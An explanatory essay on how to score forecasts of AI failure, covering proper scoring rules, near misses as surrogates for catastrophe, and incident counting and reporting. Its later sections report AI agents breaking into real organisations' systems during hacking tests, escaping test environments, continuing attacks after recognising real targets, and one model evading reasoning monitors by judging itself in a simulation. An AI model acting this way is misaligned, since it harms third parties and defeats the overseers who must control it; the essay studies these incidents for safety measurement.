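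The logarithmic score, which is also strictly proper, is −ln p if the event happens and −ln(1 − p) if it doesn't. The gap between two forecasters' scores is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio between their forecasts, so a forecaster who leads by 3 nats gave the actual outcomes about 20 times the probability that the other did.

The choice between the Brier and logarithmic scores matters for rare failures. Suppose one person gives an AI takeover a 0.1% chance, another gives it 1%, and it happens. Their Brier scores are almost the same, at 0.998 and 0.980. Their logarithmic scores are 6.9 and 4.6, a gap of 2.3 nats. The logarithmic score treats a tenfold disagreement about a small risk as a large one, which suits forecasts of catastrophe. But it gives an infinite penalty to anyone who reports 0% for an event that happens.

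### Scores for graded outcomes

If forecasters predict a quantity, such as the number of steps an agent completes, each of them gives a whole distribution. The logarithmic score becomes

−ln f(y),

where f(y) is the height of the forecaster's curve at the value that occurred. The main alternative is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz.

Here F(z) is the forecaster's probability that the result will be z or lower, and 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if the result y is z or lower and 0 otherwise. The expression inside the integral is therefore a Brier score for the question "Will the result be z or lower?" *Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (2025) explains that the CRPS adds up these Brier scores over every possible z. The total is in the units of the measure. If a forecaster predicts a single number with certainty, the total is the distance between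 that number and the result.

Suppose Nora and Omar predict how far the deepest break-in by an AI agent will get next year, on a scale of 32 steps. Nora holds the defence account and predicts a normal distribution with a mean of 12 steps. Omar holds the skill account and predicts a mean of 20. Both use a standard deviation of 4 and count reaching step 32 as failure. The deepest break-in reaches step 22.

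For a normal forecast with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the CRPS is

σ × [k(2Φ(k) − 1) + 2φ(k) − 1/√π], where k = (y − μ)/σ,

and Φ and φ are the cumulative probability and the height of the standard normal curve. The result was 2.5 standard deviations above Nora's mean and 0.5 above Omar's.

| Lower scores are better | Nora (mean 12) | Omar (mean 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast chance of failure | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 740 |
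| Brier score for failure | practically 0 | 0.000002 |
| Logarithmic score for failure | 0.0000003 | 0.00135 |
| Logarithmic score for steps | 5.43 | 2.43 |
| CRPS for steps | 7.8 | 1.3 |

Nora has a tiny lead on the yes-or-no scores, because no failure occurred and she gave failure the lower probability. She would need about 2,200 years without a failure to lead by 3 nats, while Omar gains that much from the single graded result.

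Omar was clearly better at predicting how far break-ins go, but this doesn't show that his 1-in-740 forecast of failure is right. A result of 22 is near the middle of his curve, so it provides little evidence about how steeply the curve should fall between there and 32. Suppose a third forecaster, Lena, also predicted a mean of 20 but with a standard deviation of 2. Her logarithmic score is 2.11 and her CRPS is 1.2, both better than Omar's. Yet she puts the chance of failure at one in a billion, far lower than even Nora does. Someone who chose a forecaster by the graded score and then trusted that person's failure forecast would be relying on the lowest estimate of the three.

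More years of results would show whether Lena's narrow spread or Omar's wide one is closer to the truth. But they might not establish the chance of failure, because the last few steps could depend on a barrier that no break-in has reached. A scorer should therefore publish the graded and yes-or-no scores separately instead of merging them into one ranking.

The CRPS treats all steps as equally far apart, but the number of steps completed is only a ranking. If the scorer decided that each step after the twentieth was worth three earlier ones, everyone's CRPS would change, but Omar would still lead Nora by exactly 3 nats on the logarithmic score. The logarithmic score is therefore safer for step counts, while the CRPS suits measures with real units, such as the share of files encrypted. The CRPS also has the advantage of penalizing a forecaster less harshly for one big surprise.

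### "It almost happened"

Giving forecasters credit for near misses can look like accepting an excuse. Tetlock and colleagues list the claims that an event almost happened and that it will still happen eventually among the classic defences of forecasters in trouble.

In two studies published in 1998, the psychologist Philip Tetlock tested how experts use claims that something almost happened. He asked professional observers of world politics about moments when history might have taken another course. In one study, experts tended to reject a close call if accepting it would have undermined their preferred theory of the past, a defence Tetlock called "I was not almost wrong". In the other, they tended to embrace a close call if it protected one of their own failed forecasts, which he called "I was almost right". Both defences were more common among experts who strongly preferred simple, settled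 answers.

The same people could easily use both defences on AI. If an agent reached step 22 before staff removed it, someone who predicted a takeover could say that only luck prevented one, while someone who predicted safety could say that the safeguards worked as designed. If the agent stopped at step 6 instead, the first person might say that the takeover was merely late.

Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) draws on about 29,000 predictions by 284 experts. Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that experts often called a failed prediction a near miss and asked Tetlock not to count it against them. Almost none asked him to be as lenient with their rivals. Some also said they had made "the right mistake", arguing that a false warning is better than a missed danger.

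Tetlock adjusted the scores to test whether these complaints could explain why the experts he called hedgehogs, who apply one big idea to everything, did worse than foxes, who draw on many smaller ones. According to Collins, none of the adjustments closed the gap, so bad luck on close calls was not the main reason for it. Close calls could still carry information, since the finding concerns excuses that experts made after learning the outcomes.

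Hedgehogs also learned less from surprises. Tetlock calculated how far each expert's beliefs should have shifted after an unexpected result, given the odds the expert had stated earlier. Foxes shifted about 59% of that distance and hedgehogs about 19%, and in some exercises hedgehogs shifted the wrong way.

Adjusting a yes-or-no score for near misses also gives forecasters a reason to report something other than the chance of failure, even if the scorer treats everyone alike. Suppose a near miss is scored as half a failure, with an outcome of 0.5 instead of 0. A forecaster believes there is a 10% chance of a failure, a 30% chance of a near miss and a 60% chance of neither. Under the Brier score, she gets the best expected result by reporting 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 25%, instead of 10%. Readers can't tell how much of that 25% comes from near misses.

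A graded forecast avoids this problem because each level of closeness has its own probability. It also resolves most of the objection about excuses if the forecasters record the measure, its scale, the scoring rule and their distributions before the data arrive. Omar then gets credit for the 22 steps because he gave that result a high probability in advance. Someone who had only said that a takeover was likely would get a yes-or-no score, with no credit for the near miss.

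The same rule has to apply to people who predict safety. Nora can't cancel her loss on the graded score by pointing out that there was no takeover, because the yes-or-no score already gives her credit for that. In return, she scores better than Omar whenever break-ins stop short of 16 steps, and a result of 6 would put her 5 nats ahead. Omar could not then say that he was only wrong about the timing, because he can give a separate distribution for each year if he expects the danger to come later.

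The scorer also needs a way to settle disputes over the result. Two investigators might disagree about whether an agent that copied a password file but never used it had completed a step. The forecasters could name a judge in advance and hide their forecasts from that judge until the count is final. Tetlock and colleagues suggest a similar approach to disputes in psychology, in which rival camps would stake their reputations on predictions about an experiment before anyone had seen the data.

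### The forecaster's dilemma

Even with a proper scoring rule and recorded forecasts, the scorer can distort the comparison by choosing which forecasts to score. Suppose an agent attacks 100 similar networks and takes over one. An alarmist put the chance of a takeover at 90% for every network, and a careful forecaster put it at 1%. On the network the agent took over, the alarmist's Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.01 and the careful forecaster's is 0.98. Over all 100 networks, the alarmist averages 0.80 and the careful forecaster averages 0.01.

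Lerch and colleagues point out that people often judge forecasters only after a disaster. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, the press praised the economists who had predicted it. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists of manslaughter after the L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people, although a higher court later acquitted them. If only catastrophes prompt a review, predicting catastrophe every time becomes a good strategy, a problem Lerch and colleagues call the forecaster's dilemma.

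A simulation of 10,000 observations shows how scoring forecasters only on extreme events can favor a worse forecaster. Each observation combined a predictable part with random noise. The ideal forecaster knew the predictable part. The "extremist" knew it too but always forecast 2.5 units too high. Across all observations, the ideal forecaster had a CRPS of 0.46 and the extremist 2.05, where lower is better. On the highest 5% alone, the extremist did better, with 0.79 against 0.96. The effect disappeared when the noise was small, because the ideal forecaster could then predict most of the extremes. Rare AI failures are hard to predict, so scoring forecasts only on those failures probably has the same problem.

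The mathematics shows what a cunning forecaster should do. Suppose g is the curve that she believes, and the scorer multiplies a proper score by a weight w(y) that depends on the outcome. Her best report is then

f(y) = w(y)g(y) / ∫ w(z)g(z) dz.

If the weight is 1 for outcomes above a threshold and 0 for the rest, a forecaster gets the best expected score by forecasting the distribution of extreme outcomes alone, as though an extreme event were certain, however unlikely she thinks it is.

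Choosing which forecasts to score by how badly events turned out is unfair to honest forecasters, even if nobody tries to exploit it. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) explains that extreme events will seem to have been worse than predicted even when the forecasts were well calibrated. Events chosen for their bad outcomes include many in which chance pushed the result above a sensible forecast. Grouping events by their forecast avoids this bias. For example, a scorer can take all the networks to which someone gave a 20% chance of a takeover and check whether about a fifth of them were taken over.

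Selection can also produce absurd results with real data. Lerch and colleagues compared four models of US inflation. When they scored only the quarters with high inflation, about a tenth of the total, all four seemed worse at forecasting the current quarter than four quarters ahead. They also cite Denrell and Fang's study of a *Wall Street Journal* survey, in which the economists who did best on extreme outcomes tended to be less accurate overall.

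AI incident databases record occasions when something went wrong. Scoring forecasters only on the near misses in such a database would leave out thousands of uneventful runs and favour whoever predicted the most trouble. Forecasters therefore need to agree in advance on a list of occasions, such as every month at 50 named companies, and be scored on all of them.

### Threshold-weighted scores

A scorer may still want to concentrate on serious events, since a forecaster's skill at distinguishing step 3 from step 5 matters little. The threshold-weighted CRPS does this without selecting occasions:

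twCRPS(F, y) = ∫ w(z)(F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz.

The weight now depends on the level z in each yes-or-no question, not on the outcome y. With a weight of 1 above a threshold t and 0 below it, the score leaves out questions such as "Will the agent get past step 5?" and keeps those such as "Will it get past step 25?" *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) notes that the score includes every occasion, even those on which no extreme event occurred.

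The calculation is the same as raising every value below the threshold to the threshold and then using the ordinary CRPS. *Improving probabilistic forecasts of extreme wind speeds by training statistical post-processing models* (2024) explains that only the total probability below the threshold matters, not the shape of the curve there, as with censored likelihood. A forecaster who exaggerates extreme events therefore gets a worse score every time nothing extreme happens. The threshold again has to be low enough to include near misses. *How Wet-Biased Datasets Shape the Training and Mislead the Evaluation* (2026) uses the method for rain forecasts, where differences between dry readings would otherwise dominate the score.

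Suppose 95 of 100 break-ins stop at step 10 and the other five reach step 26. Nora and Omar make the same forecasts as before for every break-in, and an alarmist predicts a mean of 28 with the same standard deviation of 4. The table shows the threshold-weighted CRPS with a threshold of 20 steps.

| Forecaster | Each break-in that stops at step 10 | Each break-in that reaches step 26 | Average of all 100 |
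|---|---|---|---|
| Nora (mean 12) | under 0.001 | 5.9 | 0.3 |
| Omar (mean 20) | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.6 |
| Alarmist (mean 28) | 5.8 | 1.3 | 5.6 |

Scoring only the five deep break-ins would rank the alarmist first and Nora last, but averaging over all 100 reverses the order. In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, a threshold at the top 5% also put the ideal forecaster back ahead of the extremist, by 0.018 to 0.575.

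Nora wins here even though her forecast gives almost no probability to the deep break-ins, which make up 5% of the total. A forecast with a 95% chance of about 10 steps and a 5% chance of about 26 would have beaten hers. The score only ranks submitted forecasts against each other, so the best of them can still be poor.

A recent dispute over weather models shows how much the choice of score can matter. In *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared three AI models with a leading physics-based model on record heat, cold and wind in 2022. The physics-based model generally won when they scored only the places and times where a record occurred, but at longer range it did considerably worse than all three AI models when they scored all the forecasts with a threshold-weighted squared error.

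The physics-based model predicted about 1.5 times as many heat records as occurred. It missed 47% of the actual records, and 65% of its predicted records were false alarms. The AI model Aurora predicted only 0.38 times as many as occurred and missed 73% of the actual records, but only 29% of its predicted records were false alarms. Scoring the models only on records that occurred left out the false alarms, which made up 86% of the physics-based model's threshold-weighted error for heat.

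But Biegert and colleagues show that the threshold-weighted squared error is itself biased, because it penalizes a false alarm three times as much as a miss of the same size. If the threshold is 20 steps, predicting 24 when the agent reaches 16 gives a penalty of 48, while predicting 16 when the agent reaches 24 gives a penalty of 16. The threshold-weighted CRPS gives a penalty of 4 in both cases. When Biegert and colleagues converted each model's forecasts into probabilities, corrected their calibration and scored them with the threshold-weighted CRPS, the physics-based model no longer won consistently, but it didn't fall far behind. The models contained similar amounts of information about extremes and differed mostly in how often they predicted them.

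A scorer who wants to compare accounts of AI risk should therefore ask for full probability distributions rather than single numbers. This also answers the experts who said they had made the right mistake by erring on the side of caution. A missed takeover may well do more harm than a false alarm, but a company can allow for that when it decides how much to spend on defences. If forecasters also build that caution into their probabilities, the company will count it twice.

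### What the forecasting tournament found

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is the largest test so far of whether accurate forecasters share a view of long-run risk. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, both superforecasters and specialists in fields such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

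Superforecasters were about as accurate as specialists answering questions in their own field. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that chance could explain. Superforecasters and specialists both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual participants did not beat two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation.

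The groups differed more on AI. The table shows how much probability each of them gave to what actually happened.

| Result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

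Multiplying the probabilities for the four results gives a likelihood ratio of about 65 to 1 in favour of the specialists. The real ratio is much smaller because the results were not independent: faster general progress in AI would raise all four. Both groups underestimated the pace of progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more.

The specialists also worried more about AI in the long run, but these results don't necessarily support their view of the risk. The questions measured what AI can do, and a person can expect rapid progress and still think that defences will hold. Both groups made the opposite mistake on green technology, expecting cheaper hydrogen and more carbon capture than there was by 2024. The specialists were further off than the superforecasters.

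The institute then checked whether accuracy on the 38 questions was correlated with participants' views of the risks by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate participants were not consistently more or less worried than the least accurate ones.

This result is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the questions did not separate the two sides well. Many were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, which is why the no-change formula did so well. Karger and colleagues also found that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. If worried and unworried people make similar forecasts for the next three years, we can't use their accuracy over those years to tell who is right about the rest of the century.

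The tournament's next group of questions resolves in 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that most participants gave very low probabilities to an existential catastrophe by then, so anyone's score will barely change if none happens. Questions about near misses might separate the two sides better if their short-range forecasts differed as much as Nora's and Omar's do.

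## When closeness to failure misleads

Nora's and Omar's scores on near misses are evidence about takeovers only if deep break-ins and takeovers have similar causes. Agents might get far into many networks through weak passwords, while the one takeover that does serious harm starts with an employee who approves a fraudulent request.

### Near-crashes and crashes

The 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study fitted 100 cars with cameras and sensors and recorded a year of ordinary driving. It captured only 69 crashes on video, too few to compare one kind of crash with another, so it also examined 760 near-crashes. In a near-crash, someone had to brake, swerve or accelerate close to the vehicle's limits to avoid a collision.

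*Evaluating the Relationship Between Near-Crashes and Crashes* (Guo, Klauer and colleagues, 2010) sets two conditions for using near-crashes as a substitute for crashes. The two should have similar causes and become more or less frequent together. The second condition held fairly well. For each additional near-crash a driver had, the expected number of crashes was 23% higher. The researchers couldn't compare causes directly, so they compared contributing factors, such as drowsiness and icy roads, and found none that appeared only in crashes.

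Adding the near-crashes to the crashes gave more precise estimates of how much various factors raise the risk, but these estimates were always lower than those from crashes alone.

Suppose, for example, that drivers are drowsy in 10% of ordinary driving and in 20 of 60 crashes. The odds of drowsiness are 1 to 9 in ordinary driving and 1 to 2 in crashes, so the odds ratio is 4.5. Alert drivers have 15 near-crashes for every crash, but drowsy drivers have only 5, because they often fail to brake in time. That makes 600 near-crashes with alert drivers and 100 with drowsy ones. Pooling them with the crashes gives 120 events with drowsy drivers and 640 with alert ones, and the odds ratio falls to 1.7. If both groups had 15 near-crashes per crash, it would stay at 4.5. In the real data, the ratio of crashes to near-crashes varied with traffic density, road surface and road alignment.

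Jonasson and Rootzen (2014), in *Internal validation of near-crashes in naturalistic driving studies*, reached a more sceptical conclusion from the same study. They used extreme value statistics to compare crashes in which a car struck the one in front with near-crashes of the same type, and found a severe discrepancy between the two with both methods they tried. They warn that any procedure for selecting near-crashes risks serious bias. In the 100-car study, for instance, sensors flagged events for review when they detected signs such as hard braking, so a near-crash could have gone unrecorded if the driver never noticed the danger and escaped by luck.

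The figures that Guo and colleagues published show a similar discrepancy for this type of crash.

| | Crashes | Near-crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Driver reacted, all types | 66% | 95% |
| Driver reacted, conflicts with the car in front | 36% | 100% |
| Average number of contributing factors, all types | 2.04 | 2.14 |
| Average number of contributing factors, conflicts with the car in front | 2.93 | 2.27 |

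Guo and colleagues argue that the difference in reactions doesn't matter for estimating risk, because a driver's reaction is not itself a risk factor. This argument is hard to accept for drowsiness and distraction, which cause crashes largely by slowing drivers' reactions.

Jonasson and Rootzen also concluded that, for this type of collision, the crashes themselves had little relevance to improving road safety. This may be because the study counted contact at any speed as a crash, so a bump in queuing traffic counted as much as a motorway collision. The fault can therefore lie in how failure is defined as well as in the near misses. A forecast that counts any unauthorised login by an AI agent as a failure could have the same problem.

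The dispute is hard to settle with only 14 crashes of this type. Johnsson attempted a much larger test in *Surrogate Measures of Safety with a Focus on Vulnerable Road Users* (2020), using three weeks of video from 26 junctions in seven European countries. The test failed because the countries' crash records were not comparable. Human observers and computers also picked out different events as dangerous. The near-crash measures partly tracked how often road users met, so a junction could look dangerous just because it was busy. In a smaller comparison of Scandinavian junctions, time to collision did measure safety to some extent.

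Johnsson describes two models of how near-crashes relate to crashes. In one, every crash starts as a dangerous situation, and the driver's response determines whether it ends in a collision. In the other, the response can lead to either a near-crash or a crash, so a crash can happen without a near-crash first. Both patterns are possible with AI. An agent that needs hours to work through a network has to pass through early stages, when someone may notice it. A model that transfers a company's money in a single action may go from normal behaviour to failure with no near miss in between.

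Investigators can test for this by comparing the causes of near misses with the causes of failures, separately for each type of event. There have been few catastrophic AI failures to compare, but investigators could use smaller ones, such as break-ins in which a company lost some data. If 60% of the near misses began with a weak password but only 2 of 20 actual losses did, the near misses would be a poor guide to the losses, because chance alone would almost never produce so large a difference.

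### The accident triangle

Factory safety managers have often assumed a fixed link between small accidents and large ones. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurer, proposed that for every major injury there are 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents with no injury. He concluded that companies could reduce major accidents by reducing minor ones. In 1966 Frank Bird analysed 1.7 million accident reports and proposed a ratio of one serious injury to 10 minor injuries, 30 accidents with damage and 600 near misses.

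The ratio of minor to serious injuries varies. A study of work in confined spaces found only 1.2 minor injuries for each serious injury or death. British figures from the mid-1990s show 207 major injuries and 2,754 minor ones for each death. Nobody can check Heinrich's figures, because the files are lost. Traffic researchers use a similar pyramid, and Johnsson reports that its shape varies with road design and the kind of manoeuvre.

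Even a correct ratio would not show that reducing minor accidents prevents major ones. Suppose a company's AI agents have 1,000 near misses a year. In 970 of them, an agent makes a small mistake, such as overwriting the wrong file, each with a 1-in-10,000 chance of serious loss. In the other 30, an agent works around an access control, each with a 1-in-50 chance. The expected number of serious losses a year is 0.097 from the small mistakes and 0.6 from the workarounds, or about 0.7 in total. If the company halves the small mistakes, near misses fall by nearly half, but expected serious losses fall by only 7%.

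Something similar happened at BP's oil refinery in Texas City, where an explosion killed 15 people in 2005. An independent panel found that BP had taken declining personal injury rates as a sign that its industrial processes were safe. But injury rates mostly reflect hazards such as falls, which have little to do with explosions. A 2010 study of the oil and gas industry found that deaths had not fallen for five to eight years, while minor accidents had fallen sharply.

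An AI company can reduce this risk by grouping near misses by the failure each could have led to and tracking each group separately. In the example, the 30 access-control events deserve far more attention than the total of 1,000.

### The CAST trial and the Prentice criterion

In medical research, a surrogate endpoint is a measure that stands in for the outcome researchers care about. The best-known failure of one involved heart attack survivors. Those with frequent extra heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly, so in the 1980s many doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed those beats.

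The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST, tested whether the drugs saved lives. The researchers first confirmed that a drug suppressed each patient's extra beats, then randomly assigned 1,498 of these patients to encainide, flecainide or a placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). The extra beats predicted death, but suppressing them with these drugs more than doubled the death rate.

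In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a criterion for a valid surrogate. Let Z be the treatment, S the surrogate and T the true outcome. The treatment has to affect the surrogate, and the surrogate has to predict the outcome. The most demanding condition is that

P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S).

Once someone knows the surrogate, knowing which treatment the patient received should not change the predicted outcome. If this had held in CAST, fewer patients on the drugs would have died, because they had fewer extra beats. But the drugs also affected the heart in some way that the count of extra beats did not reflect.

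For AI, Z could be a new safeguard or a change in training, S the number of near misses, and T a failure. Suppose a company's agents set off 100 alarms a year and 2% of these events end in serious data loss, which makes two losses a year. The company then trains the agents to set off fewer alarms, and the number falls to 20. But the training mostly removed clumsy break-ins that would not have caused a loss, and 15% of the remaining events do cause one. Losses have risen from two a year to three, even though near misses have fallen by 80%.

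The company would struggle to detect this by counting losses. To have an 80% chance of finding the difference at the usual 5% significance level, it would need about 39 years of records from before the change and another 39 from after it. Comparing the share of alarms that end in a loss would work better. That takes about 70 alarms from each period, or less than a year of records before the change and three and a half years after it.

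A rise in the share doesn't by itself mean the change did harm. Alarms fell to a fifth of their earlier number, so losses rise only if the share grows more than fivefold. If the share doubled, losses would fall by 60%, and the count of near misses would have correctly shown a benefit but exaggerated its size.

Testers could get an answer sooner by randomly assigning agents with the old and new training to copies of a company's network, and letting every attack run to its end instead of stopping it at the alarm. Medical researchers compare many trials to see whether the treatments that improve a surrogate most also save the most lives, and AI companies could compare many safeguards in the same way. Neither method works directly for a catastrophe that has never happened and that nobody can safely stage. Forecasters would have to assume that what holds for data loss also holds for the catastrophe,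 and people with different threat models may disagree about that.

### False reassurance

A near miss can also make people feel safer than they should. In January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped past the rubber O-rings that sealed a joint in one of the booster rockets. Gas had eroded O-rings on several earlier flights, once through a third of the ring's radius. Tests had shown that a ring failed only when cut one full radius deep, so managers said they had a safety factor of three.

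The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, rejected this reasoning. Engineers had designed the joint so that the rings would not erode, so any erosion meant the design was not working. Feynman compared the erosion to a crack a third of the way through a bridge beam under a normal load. Nobody understood why erosion was deep on some flights and absent on others, so there was no reason to expect erosion on the next flight to stay within a third.

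The same mistake is easy to make with a numerical margin for AI. Suppose an agent that should not have been able to encrypt any of a company's files encrypts 3.3% of them, and the forecast sets failure at 10%. The company has to explain why the agent stopped at 3.3% before anyone can claim a safety factor of three.

The Challenger record also misled people who looked only at the near misses. On the evening before the launch, managers and engineers discussed whether cold weather damaged the rings. Damage had occurred on both cool and warm days, so temperature seemed to make little difference. The effect of cold became visible when the commission later included the flights without damage. All four flights with joint temperatures of 63°F or below had damaged rings, compared with 3 of the 20 flights at 66°F or above.

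Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, asked students, NASA employees and contractors to rate a manager whose space mission succeeded, failed or narrowly escaped failure by luck. They rated the manager similarly for the success and the near miss, and much worse for the failure. In further experiments, Dillon and Tinsley told only some participants about earlier near misses. Those participants chose the riskier option more often. They felt safer, although they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure.

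A near miss should reassure people only when the barrier that failed was already well understood and the one that held was not, because the event then provides more information about the barrier that held. Suppose two independent barriers each have an estimated 10% chance of failing, based on ten trials with one failure each, so that together they let through an estimated 1% of attacks. In the next attack, the first barrier fails and the second holds. The estimates become 2 in 11 and 1 in 11, and the chance that both fail rises to 1.7%. If the estimate for the first barrier had been based on 1,000 trials, one more failure would hardly have changed it, and the combined chance would have fallen slightly, to 0.92%.

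Anthropic had to correct a reassuring interpretation of this kind in 2026. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reported in July that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during hacking tests. The models' instructions described the tests as simulations with no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the models connected. The newest of the three models stopped its attack once it recognised its target was real. The company listed this among its reasons for "cautious optimism", but warned against concluding much from three incidents.

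In a later reassessment, Anthropic restarted that model many times from the point where it had recognised a real company, and let it take up to ten more actions each time. The model backed off in 5.5% of the restarts. If every ten actions brought an independent 5.5% chance of backing off, it would have continued for about 180 actions on average. If its decisions were closely linked, it might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which is more likely. Anthropic also withdrew its July judgement that the incidents were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures.

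Restarts let analysts estimate a failure rate for a barrier that happened to hold, as the NRC's failure memory approach requires. Here they suggest that the model's restraint fails about 94% of the time over ten actions. Restarts can also show what a barrier depends on. In restarts of the incident with Claude Mythos 5, a reminder of which systems were in scope made the model stop 90% of the time when placed immediately before the next action, but only 40% of the time when placed three turns earlier.

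### Weakness or resilience

People can interpret the same near miss as evidence of weakness or strength. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that people took more risks after a near miss if they saw it as a disaster that did not occur, and more precautions if they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. The pattern held for hurricanes and deepwater oil drilling.

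The breach of Hugging Face supports both interpretations. The agents got out of their test environment and into another company's systems, which someone who holds the skill account might have expected. But according to KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down by itself, days before OpenAI traced the attack to its own test. An advocate of the defence account could call that a success.

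Supporters of each account therefore have to specify in advance which details would count for it and which against. One such detail is whether the victim notices the break-in without outside help. Suppose supporters of the defence account had predicted that 80% of victims would notice, and supporters of the skill account 30%. Hugging Face noticed, but the two organisations that Anthropic reached before its July report had not. The likelihood ratio would then be (0.3 × 0.7²)/(0.8 × 0.2²), or about 4.6 to 1 in favour of the skill account. This is only an illustration, because nobody recorded those predictions beforehand and the three victims are not a representative sample.

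Companies can also guard against hindsight by asking reviewers to judge an event before they learn how it ended. A reviewer would see the agent's actions and the state of the barriers up to the critical moment, then estimate the chance of serious harm. If other reviewers who know the event ended harmlessly give much lower estimates, the ending is probably influencing their judgement too much.

### More searching finds more near misses

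A rise in the number of near misses may mean only that people looked harder for them. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that in September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes in which models had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. The episodes ranged from failed attempts to get past a safeguard to successful escapes from a test environment. Most had caused no known real-world harm.

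The total may be less alarming than it sounds, because the companies carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, and problems in a small percentage of runs can add up to tens of thousands of episodes. Many of the tests are also designed to provoke misbehaviour. In one experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs, but the task was impossible to complete without escaping.

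Anthropic's searches for break-ins show how much a measured incident rate depends on which transcripts are searched. The first search covered 141,006 test runs and found three incidents. It missed a set of test runs that also had internet access, and in August the company found a fourth incident among them, dating from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An automated first stage flagged 9.2 million of them for closer review by Claude, and the search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. The rate fell from about one incident per 47,000 transcripts in the first search to one per 120 million in the last. This doesn't mean the models became 2,500 times safer, because the last search deliberately included huge numbers of transcripts in which a break-in was unlikely.

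Every count of near misses therefore needs a record of how many runs people searched, what kind of runs they were, and how the search worked. A company could also review a random sample of, say, 10,000 runs every quarter, using the same method each time. If the number of near misses in the sample fell from 40 to 20, chance would be an unlikely explanation. But a sample that size would almost never include anything as rare as the four break-ins, so it could only track more common problems.

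We can estimate how many near misses two independent searches both overlooked by comparing what they found. Suppose one team finds 30 and another finds 24, with 18 on both lists. The second team found 18 of the first team's 30, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all near misses, the total is 24/0.6, or 40. Together the teams found 36 different near misses, so both overlooked about four.

This estimate is too low if some near misses are hard for both teams to find, and the most serious ones may be among them. When Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning, they caught the other incidents but missed the one that worried the company most, which involved Claude Mythos 5. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, which led the monitors to judge that nobody was suffering real harm. Companies can measure this weakness by hiding known cases, including serious ones,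 among the transcripts and recording how many the search finds.

### What reporting rules leave out

The public sees only the near misses that someone chooses or has to report. A California official told a hearing in August 2026 that the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold" for mandatory reporting under SB 53, according to the news site Mission Local. OpenAI had disclosed the breach voluntarily.

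Voluntary disclosure has its own gaps. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes a disclosure framework that OpenAI published in September. The company admitted that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal", and researchers and journalists had sometimes reported incidents first. A sudden rise in OpenAI's disclosed incidents that autumn would partly reflect the new framework.

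Rules also differ in what they treat as one event. An analyst could count the attack on Hugging Face, which about 700 agents joined, as one near miss or as 700. Gomez and colleagues criticise rules that assess each incident alone, because such rules miss harm that builds up across many small incidents. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, add that no standards exist for AI incidents and that New York's RAISE Act gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting.

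GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends that governments require companies to report near misses, including those during training and testing, and that independent investigators examine the serious ones. It also suggests testing legal protection for companies that report early and candidly. If a government adopted these rules, the number of reported near misses would probably jump. Forecasters should therefore treat the date of a rule change as a break in the record, and should specify in advance whether they are forecasting the number of reported near misses or an estimated total.

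### Safeguards change after each event

Companies respond to near misses, so the system that produced one may soon no longer exist. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes changes Anthropic had made to its safeguards within a month of the July report. In September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models until it had further safeguards in place. According to Mills, some people at OpenAI regard the Hugging Face breach as a one-off, both because of such changes and because the test that led to it was unusual.

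Newer models can also behave differently from older ones. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. A forecaster who relied on the older model's record would probably expect too many near misses from the newer ones. But the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the result to real systems.

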